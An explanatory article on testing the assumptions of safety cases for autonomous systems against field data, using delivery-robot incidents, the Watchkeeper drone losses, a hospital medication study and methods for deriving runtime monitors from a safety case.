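# Checking a safety case against field data: testing design-time assumptions about autonomous systems in operation

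## What a safety case is and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers or operators usually write it before the system goes into service, and in Britain a new system in defence, nuclear power or rail needs one to win approval. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s; researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard worked out much of its theory in the 1990s. Every safety case relies on unproven assumptions about the system, its surroundings and its users, and if they are wrong, its conclusion may be wrong too. Field data offer a way to check these assumptions once the system is in operation. They consist of the system's logs, incident reports and maintenance records, together with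 observations from outside.

That check matters most for autonomous systems, machines that make decisions a human would otherwise make, with or without human supervision. McDermid (2020), in *Assuring Autonomy*, distinguishes them from machines that are merely automatic. A delivery robot that finds its own way along pavements and across roads faces an open world, complex decisions and much uncertainty. A kettle that switches itself off and a gearbox that adapts to the driver also act without a command, but they don't face those conditions, so they are only automatic.

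### The parts of the argument

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot standing in the road while the traffic has a green light. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false, and narrower sub-claims usually support it. Evidence is the factual material that supports the narrowest claims. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) count the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis among the sources of evidence.

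The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning one that the safety case's authors take as given. An assumption is not in itself a mistake, because every argument relies on some statements it doesn't support. Writing assumptions down shows the reader which statements those are.

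The operational design domain sets the limits within which the argument applies: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers designed the system. The term comes from road vehicles, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses "operational domain model" for the same idea in other machines. "The robot does not work in snow" is a limit that the company chooses, whereas "the robot notices when snow begins to fall" may be false, and is an assumption if the safety case contains no evidence for it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a model argument that splits the top claim into one part for the system inside its domain and another for the system outside it, whether a human has taken control or the machine has left the domain by accident.

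Suppose a company wants its robots to cross roads at traffic signals in one city. The following argument for this is invented and far shorter than a real one.

- Top claim: the robot is safe enough to cross roads at signal-controlled crossings in the city centre, by day and by night, except in snow.
- Reasoning: the claim holds if the company has dealt with each hazard it has identified.
- Sub-claim 1: the robot does not enter a crossing while the pedestrian signal is red. Evidence: tests of its signal recognition on recorded images, and trials on a closed track.
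- Sub-claim 2: the robot leaves the road before the traffic gets a green light. Evidence: timed trials on the longest crossings.
- Sub-claim 3: a robot that cannot read the signal waits at the kerb and calls a remote operator. Evidence: tests in which engineers cover or disable the cameras.
- Assumption A (environment): nothing near a signal looks like a green pedestrian light to the cameras.
- Assumption B (machine): a robot that starts across a road does not break down halfway.
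- Assumption C (people): a remote operator answers within ten seconds and judges the scene correctly.
- Assumption D (test data): the recorded images represent the crossings, hours and weather that the robots will meet.
- Assumption E (other road users): drivers who turn across the crossing give way to the robot.

"Safe enough" needs a definition, such as a maximum rate of injuries per million crossings. Hawkins and colleagues take this definition as an input to their method, because it depends on how people perceive risk, on what benefits they expect in return, and on ethical questions that engineering does not settle.

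Engineers often draw an argument like this one as a diagram, and a widely used notation for doing so is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at York in the early 1990s. Claims go in rectangles, the reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims goes in a parallelogram, references to evidence go in circles, and assumptions go in ovals marked with the letter A. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to its context and assumptions. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath its claim, so a false assumption near the top of the diagram can undermine much of the evidence at the bottom.

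Drawing an argument makes it easier to follow and dispute, but SCSC warns that using the notation does not show that the argument is true. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call it poor, but point out that hardly any safety activity has better evidence. They treat confirmation bias as a credible criticism. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe may notice evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence that does not. Assumptions are especially exposed to this bias because the engineers who made them did not have to produce evidence for them.

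### What the assumptions concern

An accident in Tallinn shows how assumptions about the environment and the machine can fail together. On the evening of 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, according to the city's transport company, as reported in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus struck the robot, and up to nine passengers were injured. Starship Technologies, the robot's maker, blamed darkness, a lit advertisement behind the signals and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that the company also said a light sensor was not working properly. This is the company's own account, not an official finding. If it is right, assumption A in a safety case would have been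 false at that junction, and so would any assumption that the robot's sensors were working.

The injured people were inside the bus, and they fell because the driver tried to avoid the robot. An analysis that considered only a small, slow machine bumping into pedestrians would have left them out. It would have rested on the assumption, probably unwritten, that harm comes only from contact with the robot.

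In January 2026, a train struck a robot from the American company Coco that had stopped on railway tracks in Miami, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*. This incident corresponds to Assumption B. Even good tests of signal recognition would not have covered it, because a robot can choose the right moment to cross and still fail to reach the other side.

Assumptions about people concern those who supervise, maintain and use the system. Assumption C may be harder to meet than it looks, because a remote operator may be watching several robots, see the junction through a poor video link and have only a few seconds to understand it. McDermid and colleagues suggest that sharing control between a human and a machine may be riskier than using a more autonomous system, because supervision and handover are hard to do well.

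The safety case needs a separate assumption about its test data, assumption D, because test results apply to the street only to the extent that the tests resemble it. Assumption D can be false even if every test report is accurate. For example, a signal classifier's score of 99.9% on daytime images is little evidence of how well it will work at a crossing at night with an advertisement behind the lights.

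Assumptions about other road users depend on local rules and habits. In April 2020, a robot waiting on a pavement in Tallinn set off while a bus was turning in front of it and drove into the bus's wheel, causing only scratches. In its report *Невозможное возможно?*, the newspaper Rus.Postimees reminded drivers that a delivery robot has no right of way, except when a car turns into a road that the robot is already crossing. It added that stopping for a waiting robot was pointless because the robot takes so long to set off. A safety case that assumed drivers would give way to a robot at the kerb would have conflicted with both the law and the advice in the local press.

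Outsiders can struggle to tell which kind of assumption has failed. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies smashed the glass of Chicago bus shelters within days of each other, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Coco, which ran one of the robots, said this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles. Neither company gave a cause in its statement. Glass that the sensors detect poorly, a faulty sensor, or test data with too few glass walls could each lead to the same collision, and each would need a different remedy.

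### False from the start, or false later

An assumption may already be false, unnoticed, when the company approves the safety case, or it may become false later. The advertisement in Tallinn could be an example of either, and the press reports do not make clear which. If it already stood behind the signal when robots first used the junction, an assumption like A was false from the start. A Starship manager said after the accident, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026), that the company's robots had successfully crossed at that junction more than 4,000 times. An error can stay hidden through that many crossings if it appears only when darkness, a certain angle and a weak sensor coincide. If someone put up the advertisement only a week before the accident, the assumption was true for nearly all of those crossings.

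Some assumptions clearly become false during operation. A sensor that worked when it left the factory may degrade, a city may shorten the green phase at a crossing, or a software update may change how long a robot waits at the kerb.

The difference affects what the company should do next and how it should read the field data. An assumption that was false from the start points to a weakness in the original analysis, and the same people using the same methods may have made other errors like it. The evidence that depended on the assumption was never as strong as it looked. When an assumption has become false in service, the original approval may have been sound, and the company urgently needs to find out when the change happened and why nobody caught it sooner. Crossings from before the change are weak evidence of the risk after it, so a total that pools the two periods can make a new danger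 look small.

### Approval before deployment

Approval before deployment works well when the machine and its surroundings will stay much as the engineers analysed them. The Docklands Light Railway in London, for example, has long run autonomously, with physical barriers that keep people off its tracks and a signalling system that controls train movements. McDermid and colleagues report that railways of this kind have good safety records. Their engineers could state what a train had to do and list most of the situations it would meet, and the barriers and signals help prevent situations that aren't on the list.

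There is no such guarantee on a road or a shared pavement. The environment is complex and changing, and the machine's sensors capture only part of it. The task is also only partly defined. Someone driving from York to London makes countless decisions that no instructions cover, and the developers of an autonomous vehicle have to hand those decisions to a machine. In 2022, according to ZDNet Korea, a Serve Robotics robot drove through a police cordon at the scene of a shooting. Its developers might have anticipated that situation, but no developer can list every such situation.

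Machine learning adds to the difficulty. Developers train a learned component on examples instead of specifying its behaviour, so they have no full description of the intended behaviour to check it against. In service, the component receives inputs that were not in its training data. The streets where it operates also change over time, and the component itself changes if the company retrains it. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, attribute the uncertainty in assuring such systems to the complexity that artificial intelligence and an open environment create together.

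Safety analysis before deployment remains necessary. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, and a company that skipped the analysis would discover hazards by exposing the public to them. But approval based on this analysis is provisional. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues covers only activities before deployment and leaves the management of safety in operation to other work. Habli and colleagues cite researchers at Adelard who said in 2000, before the present generation of autonomous systems, that a safety case should last as long as the system does.

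### Monitoring a mission and testing the safety case

An autonomous system can use operational data while it is running. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety monitor with three guards, which watch the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and with recovery actions for when something is wrong. On a delivery robot, a health guard might detect that the light sensor has stopped responding and hold the robot at the kerb. It has perhaps a second to do so. If it succeeds, that crossing ends without harm, but the safety case does not change.

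Analysis across many missions runs over weeks or months and is used to test the safety case. The company's engineers might collect every crossing by every robot over half a year, count how often a robot entered on red, and compare that rate with the rate the safety case allows. If they found that most of the errors happened after dark at a few junctions, they would have reason to doubt assumption A, keep the robots away from those junctions, and re-examine the test data. After the Tallinn accident, Starship routed its robots around the junction while it investigated, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents.

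A monitor's records can feed this wider analysis. Suppose the safety case assumes two sensor failures a month across the fleet, but the health guard stops robots for that reason forty times in one month. Even if all those missions ended safely, the assumption was wrong by a factor of twenty. The guard is also part of the machine, so the safety case includes claims about it too. A fault the guard misses will not appear in its log, so finding it requires comparing the log with other records, such as video, maintenance reports or complaints from the public.

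*Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) proposes a way to organise the analysis across missions. In this approach, machine learning helps to draw evidence from operation so that engineers can revise the safety case as the system's behaviour evolves.

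## The "world as imagined" and the "world as observed"

The framework that McDermid, Jia and Habli published in 2019 builds on a distinction from the study of human work. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel separates "work as imagined", how managers and designers picture a job, from "work as done", what people actually do. A hospital's procedure may tell a nurse to give a drug at eight o'clock, but on a ward that is one nurse short, the patient may get it at half past nine. Hollnagel regards such differences as normal and often necessary to get the work done. A safety analysis based only on the procedure would miss them.

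McDermid, Jia and Habli adapted Hollnagel's terms "work as imagined" and "work as done". They replaced "work" with "world" because the safety of an autonomous system depends on streets, weather and bystanders as well as on how somebody performs a task. They replaced "done" with "observed" because a company cannot directly see what a thousand robots did last month. It has their logs and its analysts' interpretation of them, and both can be wrong.

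### Four parts and the gaps between them

The framework has four parts. The real world is where the machine operates and where people get hurt. The world as imagined consists of design models, simulations and safety analyses made before deployment. The world as observed consists of operational data and the results of analysing them. The fourth part is the safety case, which at first relies on the world as imagined. Engineers revise it as operational evidence arrives, which makes it a dynamic safety case.

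The world as imagined differs from the real one in five ways. The examples use the hypothetical delivery robot from the previous section.

- Assumptions: the safety case takes it as given that turning drivers give way to the robot, and some don't.
- Framing: the analysts decide what the problem includes, and they may leave out people such as the bus passengers injured in Tallinn.
- Model fidelity: the simulator treats wet and dry tarmac alike, so the simulated robot always stops in the same distance.
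- Training data: the images that the developers used to train the signal classifier include few crossings at night.
- Uncertainty: before deployment nobody knows how often children will step in front of the robot, yet the risk estimate needs a figure.

The gaps between the real world and the world as observed come from sensing, the limits of algorithms, failures, human performance and computing resources. All five can affect the record of one crossing. Suppose the robot enters the road on red. Its camera picks up mostly glare, and the classifier labels the glare "green". A broken light sensor keeps sending the last plausible value. The remote operator, busy with another robot, does not flag the event, and the robot deletes the video that evening because its storage is full. The log now contains an ordinary crossing on green, so an analyst who uses it to count entries on red will count this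 crossing as a success.

Gaps in either world can also carry over to the other. Engineers choose the sensors and log entries before deployment, based on the hazards they have thought of, so the log may have no entry for a hazard they missed. If they then build the next simulator from field recordings, it will lack anything the cameras did not record.

A match between prediction and data is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may contain the same error. If they disagree, engineers at least know that one of them is wrong and where to look. A company whose logs show no robot entering a crossing on red should check some crossings against a source that does not depend on the robot's own perception, such as the city's traffic cameras.

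*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), an earlier paper co-written by two of the York researchers, helps to separate the kinds of mistake in the world as imagined. It arranges the flaws of quantitative risk assessment in a five-level hierarchy. At the lowest level, the analysis is too poorly recorded for anyone to repeat. At the second, others can repeat the analysis, but it does not describe the real system. At the third, it describes the system but gives inaccurate results. At the fourth, it is accurate, but the analysts cannot fully defend it against a sceptic. The fifth level is the ideal.

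Counting events in operation can correct an analysis that describes the right events but gets their rates wrong. More counting won't fix a framing gap, which is lower in the hierarchy. If the analysis leaves out the bus passengers, nobody is counting them, so someone has to read the accident report and change the analysis. Even that is difficult if the company kept no record of its original assumptions, because nobody can tell which part of the analysis the report contradicts.

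### The Watchkeeper losses

McDermid, Jia and Habli use Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, as an example of how far the two worlds can diverge. The aircraft has a wingspan of about eleven metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms. An onboard computer has full control of the flying surfaces, and the ground crew can send it commands but cannot move the surfaces directly. Thales became the main contractor in 2005 and expected the drone to be ready for initial use by June 2010, but the Army did not begin flying it until 2014.

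Five Watchkeeper aircraft had crashed by the time the framework appeared. The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) covers the first crash, at West Wales Airport in October 2014, and the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK006) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* covers the second, at Boscombe Down in November 2015. Two more aircraft fell into Cardigan Bay in February and March 2017, and the fifth crashed while trying to land at West Wales Airport in June 2018. A footnote in the report on the fourth crash mistakenly swaps the places and dates of the first two.

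According to McDermid, Jia and Habli, the loss rate was far above the prediction. Army Technology's *Watchkeeper life ends early in new wave of UK defence cuts* reports that the fleet had flown close to 4,000 hours by November 2024, with eight aircraft lost. That is about one loss per 500 hours, for an airframe with a design life of 6,000 hours. Janes counted seven acknowledged losses, which gives about one per 570 hours. Both rates pool different builds of the aircraft and different kinds of flying. *Watchkeeper drones scrapped* (2024), by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against military drones, reports that apart from about 140 hours over Afghanistan and 21 flights over the English Channel, the aircraft flew only on training flights or stayed in storage. The rates therefore describe a fleet in training and trials and are a poor guide to the loss rate in a war.

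The Army and Thales described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, but that design claim had already failed before the 2017 crashes. The head of the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety regulator, rejected it after the second loss, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

The third crash occurred during a trial of the de-icing system, when the aircraft had flown less than 33 hours in total. Watchkeeper measures its airspeed with two heated tubes, called pitots, that face into the airflow. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) concludes that moisture very probably blocked both tubes after a long flight in cloud and rain. The software then calculated a false airspeed and changed the throttle and the angle of the aircraft in response. The aircraft pitched up and down more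 and more violently, stalled, and spun into the sea from about 2,500 feet.

The crew had stayed within the limits of the flight permit, which cautioned against flying in rain of 8 millimetres an hour. The recorded rainfall never exceeded 5. The limits were therefore wrong, and the inquiry suggested that Thales had overestimated the aircraft's ability to fly in cloud and rain. The computer's logic for rejecting a faulty airspeed reading was designed to catch the failure of a single sensor, but the same moisture disabled both. The software responded correctly to the airspeed it had calculated, but that airspeed was false, so its protective manoeuvres made matters worse.

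On two earlier flights, 164 and 493, the crew received cautions about the airspeed system, and the computer recorded what happened. Thales only partly analysed the recordings. When the inquiry panel examined them in detail, it found that Thales's British staff did not fully understand the logic for rejecting bad readings. The staff had the data they needed to question their assumption about that logic months before the crash.

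The fourth loss is an even clearer case. The flight computer has two halves, Side A and Side B, each able to fly the aircraft alone. Side B normally follows Side A so that it can take over. On 24 March 2017, about twenty minutes after take-off on a training flight, control passed from Side A to Side B, but Side B was in standby and did not fly the aircraft. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) attributes the switch, on the balance of probabilities, to a failed fuse or capacitor. The cause could not be confirmed because most of the wreckage stayed on the seabed. The computer's monitor could detect that Side B was running, but not which mode it was in.

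Two fault codes, 644 and 649, would have revealed the problem before take-off. Side B worked normally when only one of them appeared, but when both did, it had no data link, so it never received the command to leave standby and stayed there for the whole flight. Both codes had appeared on at least eleven of this aircraft's flights in the six weeks before it crashed. Of 80 flights from the airfield with full data, 39 had one code or both. Maintainers had been reporting the codes since 2013, and a procedure for dealing with them had existed since August of that year, but the staff at the airfield were surprised when the inquiry found it. They had come to regard the two codes together as acceptable. This is practical drift, a gradual departure from the approved way of operating that raises the risk before any accident shows it.

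A simple calculation shows how much safety disappears when the backup is in standby. Let p be the chance that Side A fails during a flight and, independently, the chance that a working Side B fails as well. Let f be the share of flights on which Side B is stuck in standby. Leaving aside a further backup for the failure of both sides, the chance of losing control is

f × p + (1 − f) × p².

Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a thousand. If Side B always follows Side A, the crew loses control on one flight in a million. If Side B is stuck on one flight in ten, the figure becomes about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The second calculation keeps the same reliability for the parts and drops only the assumption that the backup is ready, which anyone with the fault logs could have tested by counting.

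The ministry's safety assessment could not have exposed the error, however good its figures for p, because it concentrated on the integrity of individual units, especially their software, and neglected how the units interact. In the hierarchy of Rae et al., this is a failure to describe the real system.

The Defence Safety Authority made three criticisms in its comments on both 2017 losses: the ministry and Thales did not fully understand the system and how its parts worked together, they made too little use of simulation and of the data they collected, and the aircraft put a disproportionate workload on the people who flew and maintained it. The aircraft's flight reference cards, which set out the crew's checks and drills for normal and emergency operation, ran to 265 pages, against 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter, and frequent alerts distracted the crews. Under these conditions, a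 crew may learn to ignore warnings or be unable to find the page that explains them, so logging a warning may do little to help.

The fleet is near the end of its service. Drone Wars lists two further crashes in 2022. In November 2024 the government decided to retire Watchkeeper from March 2025. The reason given in the explanation published by UK Parliament was the rapid advance of drone technology since 2010, not the accidents. The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025) reported that the date then moved to March 2026 and again to March 2027. The defence minister Pollard (2026) confirmed the 2027 date in February 2026, in *Watchkeeper WK450*. *Tekever AR5 drones selected to replace British Army's Watchkeeper fleet* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the ministry chose Tekever's AR5 drone as the replacement in July 2026. Janes reports that the plan is for six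 aircraft at first and up to 24 by 2029.

### Jia's hospital study

The authors applied the framework once, to hospital patients, with no autonomous system involved. Jia studied patients recovering from thoracic surgery such as oesophagectomy, the removal of all or part of the gullet. These patients are prone to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Many already take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, and missing doses after the operation can trigger atrial fibrillation. Doses can be missed because a patient who has just had this operation can't simply swallow a tablet.

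*Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) represents the world as imagined with a pathway for feeding and medication after the operation, and a flowchart of the decisions involved in prescribing and giving a drug. Jia then applied SHARD, a hazard analysis method from software engineering. For each step, the analyst asks what would happen if its output were missing, unwanted, too early, too late or wrong, then looks for ways to prevent or limit the effects of any deviation that could realistically occur and do harm. The main concern here was omission, where a patient who took beta-blockers before surgery does not get them afterwards.

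For the world as observed, Jia used MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. She selected variables and learned a Bayesian network from them. This is a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend on one another, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Take three of the variables that matter here: L for low blood pressure, B for receiving a beta-blocker after surgery, and F for atrial fibrillation. If low blood pressure influences the other two, and the drug influences the heart rhythm, the network expresses the probability of any combination as

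P(L, B, F) = P(L) × P(B | L) × P(F | L, B).

The term P(B | L) is the probability of receiving the drug given the patient's blood pressure. In structure learning, an algorithm searches for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the records, so the analyst doesn't draw them by hand. The analyst then compares this arrangement with the causes predicted in the hazard analysis. A predicted cause may have no visible effect in the records, or the algorithm may find a link that nobody predicted.

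Among patients who had taken beta-blockers before thoracic surgery, Jia then estimated how receiving the drug after surgery affected atrial fibrillation, and how low blood pressure affected whether patients received it. The effect of blood pressure matters because a beta-blocker lowers it further, so a doctor may have a good reason to withhold the drug. If most omissions happen for this reason, requiring the drug for every patient would be dangerous. Jia ended by using the analysis of the records in a safety case, with an argument for preventing atrial fibrillation that gives particular attention to omitted beta-blockers.

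The analysis also revealed unexpected patterns in nursing, which the framework is meant to find. Such patterns need interpretation before anyone acts on them. The nurses may work differently from the procedure, or they may follow it and fill in the records at the end of a shift. An electronic record shows when somebody entered the dose, which isn't always when the patient received it.

*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and McDermid, 2021, preprint) adds process mining to the method. Process mining reconstructs the order of events from their timestamps, so it can show that ward staff regularly take steps in an order that is not in the official pathway. Jia and colleagues claim only that the combination could help hospitals manage the risk of medication errors. That caution is appropriate, because the study looked back at existing records and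 did not test whether a hospital that used the results harmed fewer patients.

### Approval in two phases

If some assumptions can be tested only in operation, a regulator can't reasonably expect a complete safety case beforehand. McDermid, Jia and Habli therefore propose approval in two phases. The regulator would first allow limited operation based on the world as imagined, and grant full approval only after data from that operation had supported the safety case or led engineers to correct it.

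For the delivery robot, the first approval might cover twenty robots at ten crossings, in daylight, with a remote operator watching each one. The company would collect data to check its assumptions about signals, breakdowns and drivers. If the robots mistook an advertisement for a green light, few people would be exposed to the error, and the company could correct it before putting a thousand robots on the streets.

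The limits that make the first phase safer also make it less informative. The company learns little about how a thousand robots will perform at night, with one operator for every ten, by closely watching twenty in daylight. It could widen the limits in steps and check the relevant assumptions at each, but that would mean many approvals instead of two. Rare accidents may not occur during a small trial. People on the pavement are also part of the trial without having agreed to it, so the company has to show in the first safety case that even limited operation is safe enough.

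Watchkeeper's history suggests that a regulator who grants a first approval should also specify who will analyse the field data, against which assumptions, and what result would stop the second approval. The Army's version had an initial release to service from February 2014, while Thales flew the upgraded version under test permits that set limits for each kind of flight. Approval was therefore already staged, and the aircraft recorded large amounts of data on every flight, but nobody had both the duty and the knowledge to compare those data with the safety assessment. The ministry's supervising team had no aircrew with experience of flight testing, and it overlooked shortcomings in the plan for the icing trial.

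### How well the framework holds up

In 2019 nobody had applied the framework to an autonomous system, and the fuller accounts that Jia and her colleagues published in 2021 also concern hospitals. The closest example to an autonomous system is in her thesis, which examines a program that recommends doses of drugs to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. The program did not treat anyone; she compared its doses with those that clinicians had given to patients in a set of test records. She concludes that there are "potentially" opportunities in other fields as well.

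Moving from a hospital ward to a street is a large step. In a hospital, nurses and doctors who can see the patient write the records. A robot's log comes largely from the sensors and software whose performance is in question, so gaps in sensing and algorithms matter much more. A street also has no equivalent of the patient's chart, where staff note harm whether or not they caused it. A pedestrian who stumbles while avoiding a robot may go home without telling anyone.

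Watchkeeper shows that the gaps are real, but it isn't a test of the framework either, because an analyst with ten kinds of gap to choose from can classify almost any accident once its causes are known. In a proper test, engineers would have to use the framework on a system in service and find a false assumption before it led to harm. Machine learning might have added little in the Watchkeeper case, since counting the flights with both fault codes and asking what the codes meant for Side B would have been enough. It is more likely to help where the dangerous pattern involves many variables at once, such as darkness, viewing angle and a weakening sensor.

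Learned correlations also need care, because they are not causes. The following invented figures are for 200 patients who took beta-blockers before surgery, in a world where the drug has no effect on atrial fibrillation.

| Patients | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 20 patients, 8 with atrial fibrillation | 80 patients, 32 with atrial fibrillation |
| Normal blood pressure | 80 patients, 8 with atrial fibrillation | 20 patients, 2 with atrial fibrillation |
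| All | 100 patients, 16 with atrial fibrillation | 100 patients, 34 with atrial fibrillation |

Within each blood-pressure group, the rate of atrial fibrillation is the same with or without the drug: 40% in the first row and 10% in the second. Yet among all patients, those who missed the drug have atrial fibrillation more than twice as often, because doctors withheld it mainly from patients who were already at higher risk. An analyst can avoid mistaking the omission for a cause by comparing patients within each group, but only if the database includes blood pressure.

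The direction of an arrow can be just as uncertain. Low blood pressure may lead a doctor to withhold a beta-blocker, and a beta-blocker may cause low blood pressure. Since P(L) × P(B | L) equals P(B) × P(L | B), both explanations can fit records of these two variables equally well. The times of the measurements and a clinician's knowledge can help decide between them. For an autonomous system, engineers often run an experiment instead. If they suspect that an advertisement is causing the signal classifier's errors, they can cover the advertisement and see whether the errors stop.

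The machine-learning analysis also needs its own assurance, because it provides evidence for a safety case. An analyst who tests every pair among twenty variables makes 190 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten of them will look significant by chance even if no two variables are related. Investigating a false alarm takes time, but the analyst can then dismiss it. A missed pattern is more dangerous, because its absence looks like evidence of safety. The analysis therefore needs much stronger support when a company uses it to argue that nothing is wrong than when the company uses it to decide what to investigate.

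The York group's later work answers some of these points. In her thesis, Jia examines methods for explaining what a learned model does. Her example is a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. Some methods rank the inputs by importance or identify the training examples that influenced the model most. Others find a change in a patient's data that would have changed the prediction. A clinician can use these methods to notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. They don't show that a relation is causal, because an explanation of the model is limited by how accurately the model represents the patients.

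Burton and McDermid connect the uncertainty in automated driving to what ISO 21448 calls the safety of the intended functionality, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The loss over Cardigan Bay in February 2017 was a similar case. The pitots were working before take-off and their heaters were on, but the design could not cope with weather that the permit allowed. A company that monitors only component failures would miss such hazards.

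In their 2024 article, McDermid and colleagues propose adding new methods to the established safety processes, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. On this view, comparing the two worlds supplements hazard analysis but cannot replace it. Jia's study likewise began with a hazard analysis, and she then searched the records for the causes it had identified.

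## Writing assumptions so that operation can refute them

Engineers can search the records for a predicted problem only if the prediction is written in a form that the records could contradict. A finished safety case rarely states all its predictions this way, because it was written to support approval, and wording such as "the test platform is sufficiently representative" is good enough for that. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) describes a method for using a finished safety case to list what to monitor in operation.

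### From a claim to a trigger

The method adds the case against each part of the argument to the case for it. A challenge claim is a statement that would undermine part of the safety case if it proved true. Counter-evidence is an observation that supports a challenge claim. If the engineers find a challenge valid, the part of the argument that it concerns is "defeated". In a GSN diagram, a dotted arrow runs from the challenge to that part. Before deployment, all the challenges are hypothetical. The engineers work through the safety case in five steps:

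1. Take one element of the argument, which may be a claim, a step of reasoning, a piece of evidence, an item of context or an assumption.
2. Ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it.
3. Write the answer as a challenge claim.
4. Name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge claim.
5. Decide what to monitor, by what criterion to judge it, and what trigger to use. The trigger is the value or event at which the engineers treat the data as counter-evidence.

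Hawkins and Ryan Conmy work through the example of a self-driving car whose object detector has to meet a safety requirement. The safety case supports this claim in two ways. One line of argument relies on tests, and includes sub-claims that the test cases cover the conditions in which the car will drive and that the test platform resembles the real car. The other relies on how the developers designed and built the detector, and includes a design review that found no hazardous errors. The published extract contains five challenges:

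- The detector performs worse on the road than the requirement allows. This challenges the main claim.
- The car meets conditions unlike those that the developers predicted. This challenges the claim about the test cases.
- Somebody has changed the vehicle since deployment, so the test platform may no longer resemble it.
- People have found bugs in the detector's software, contrary to the claim that the design has no hazardous errors.
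- Somebody has updated the detector, so the argument about its development concerns an older version.

Performance below the requirement contradicts the safety case directly. A changed vehicle or an updated detector only means that the existing evidence no longer applies to the car now on the road. With a new camera, the detector may work as well as before or better, but the operator can't tell that from the old test report. An operator who treated every such change as proof of danger would ground cars unnecessarily, but ignoring the changes would mean relying on tests of a different system.

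The following table gives eight of the nine items of counter-evidence for which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy define monitoring, in slightly shortened wording.

| Counter-evidence | What to monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in operation | Pedestrians that the fleet fails to detect | Missed detections per 1,000 miles | Rate more than 10% above the rate in the test results |
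| Observations of the operating context | Camera images from within the operational design domain | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images outside the distribution of the test data |
| Vehicle change reports | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Changes that may affect the software's performance | Notice of a change to the vehicle |
| Software bug reports | Errors discovered in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of such an error |
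| Incident reports | Reports from the vehicle's operators | Incidents related to object detection | Notice of one that may be hazardous |
| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Camera drift measurements | Drift in the camera's images | Rate of drift | Rate above the design assumption |
| Detector software update | Software version | Change to the detector | A version running without approval |

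The 10% margin in the first row is an early warning. In the example, the detector did much better in tests than the requirement demanded, so a miss rate slightly above the test result still meets the requirement but suggests that something in the argument is wrong. That row is also the hardest to put into practice, because a car doesn't log the pedestrians it fails to detect.

Much of the monitoring in the table depends on people rather than sensors. Someone in a workshop has to report a replaced camera, and someone else has to check whether the change affects the software. For a privately owned car, the information may come from the owner, an independent garage and the manufacturer, possibly in different countries. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore want a named organisation to collect it. They also expect that organisation to review all the criteria regularly, even if no trigger has fired,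 and to look for monitors to add.

### Monitors chosen by judgement or by available data

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy developed the method because they found that engineers usually choose monitors by judgement or use whatever information is available. Much of the research they cite concerns monitors for a single hazard, such as trucks in a convoy driving too close together. Even if such a monitor works well, it does not show whether the company is monitoring everything its safety case relies on.

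If each monitor is linked to a claim, reviewers can spot claims that have no monitor, and somebody then has to add one or justify its absence. When a trigger fires, reviewers can also use the link to find which part of the argument to re-examine. A company that starts from the available data has no such check. It may have ten thousand hours of battery temperatures and nothing on whether drivers give way to its robots, yet its monitoring looks thorough because there is so much data.

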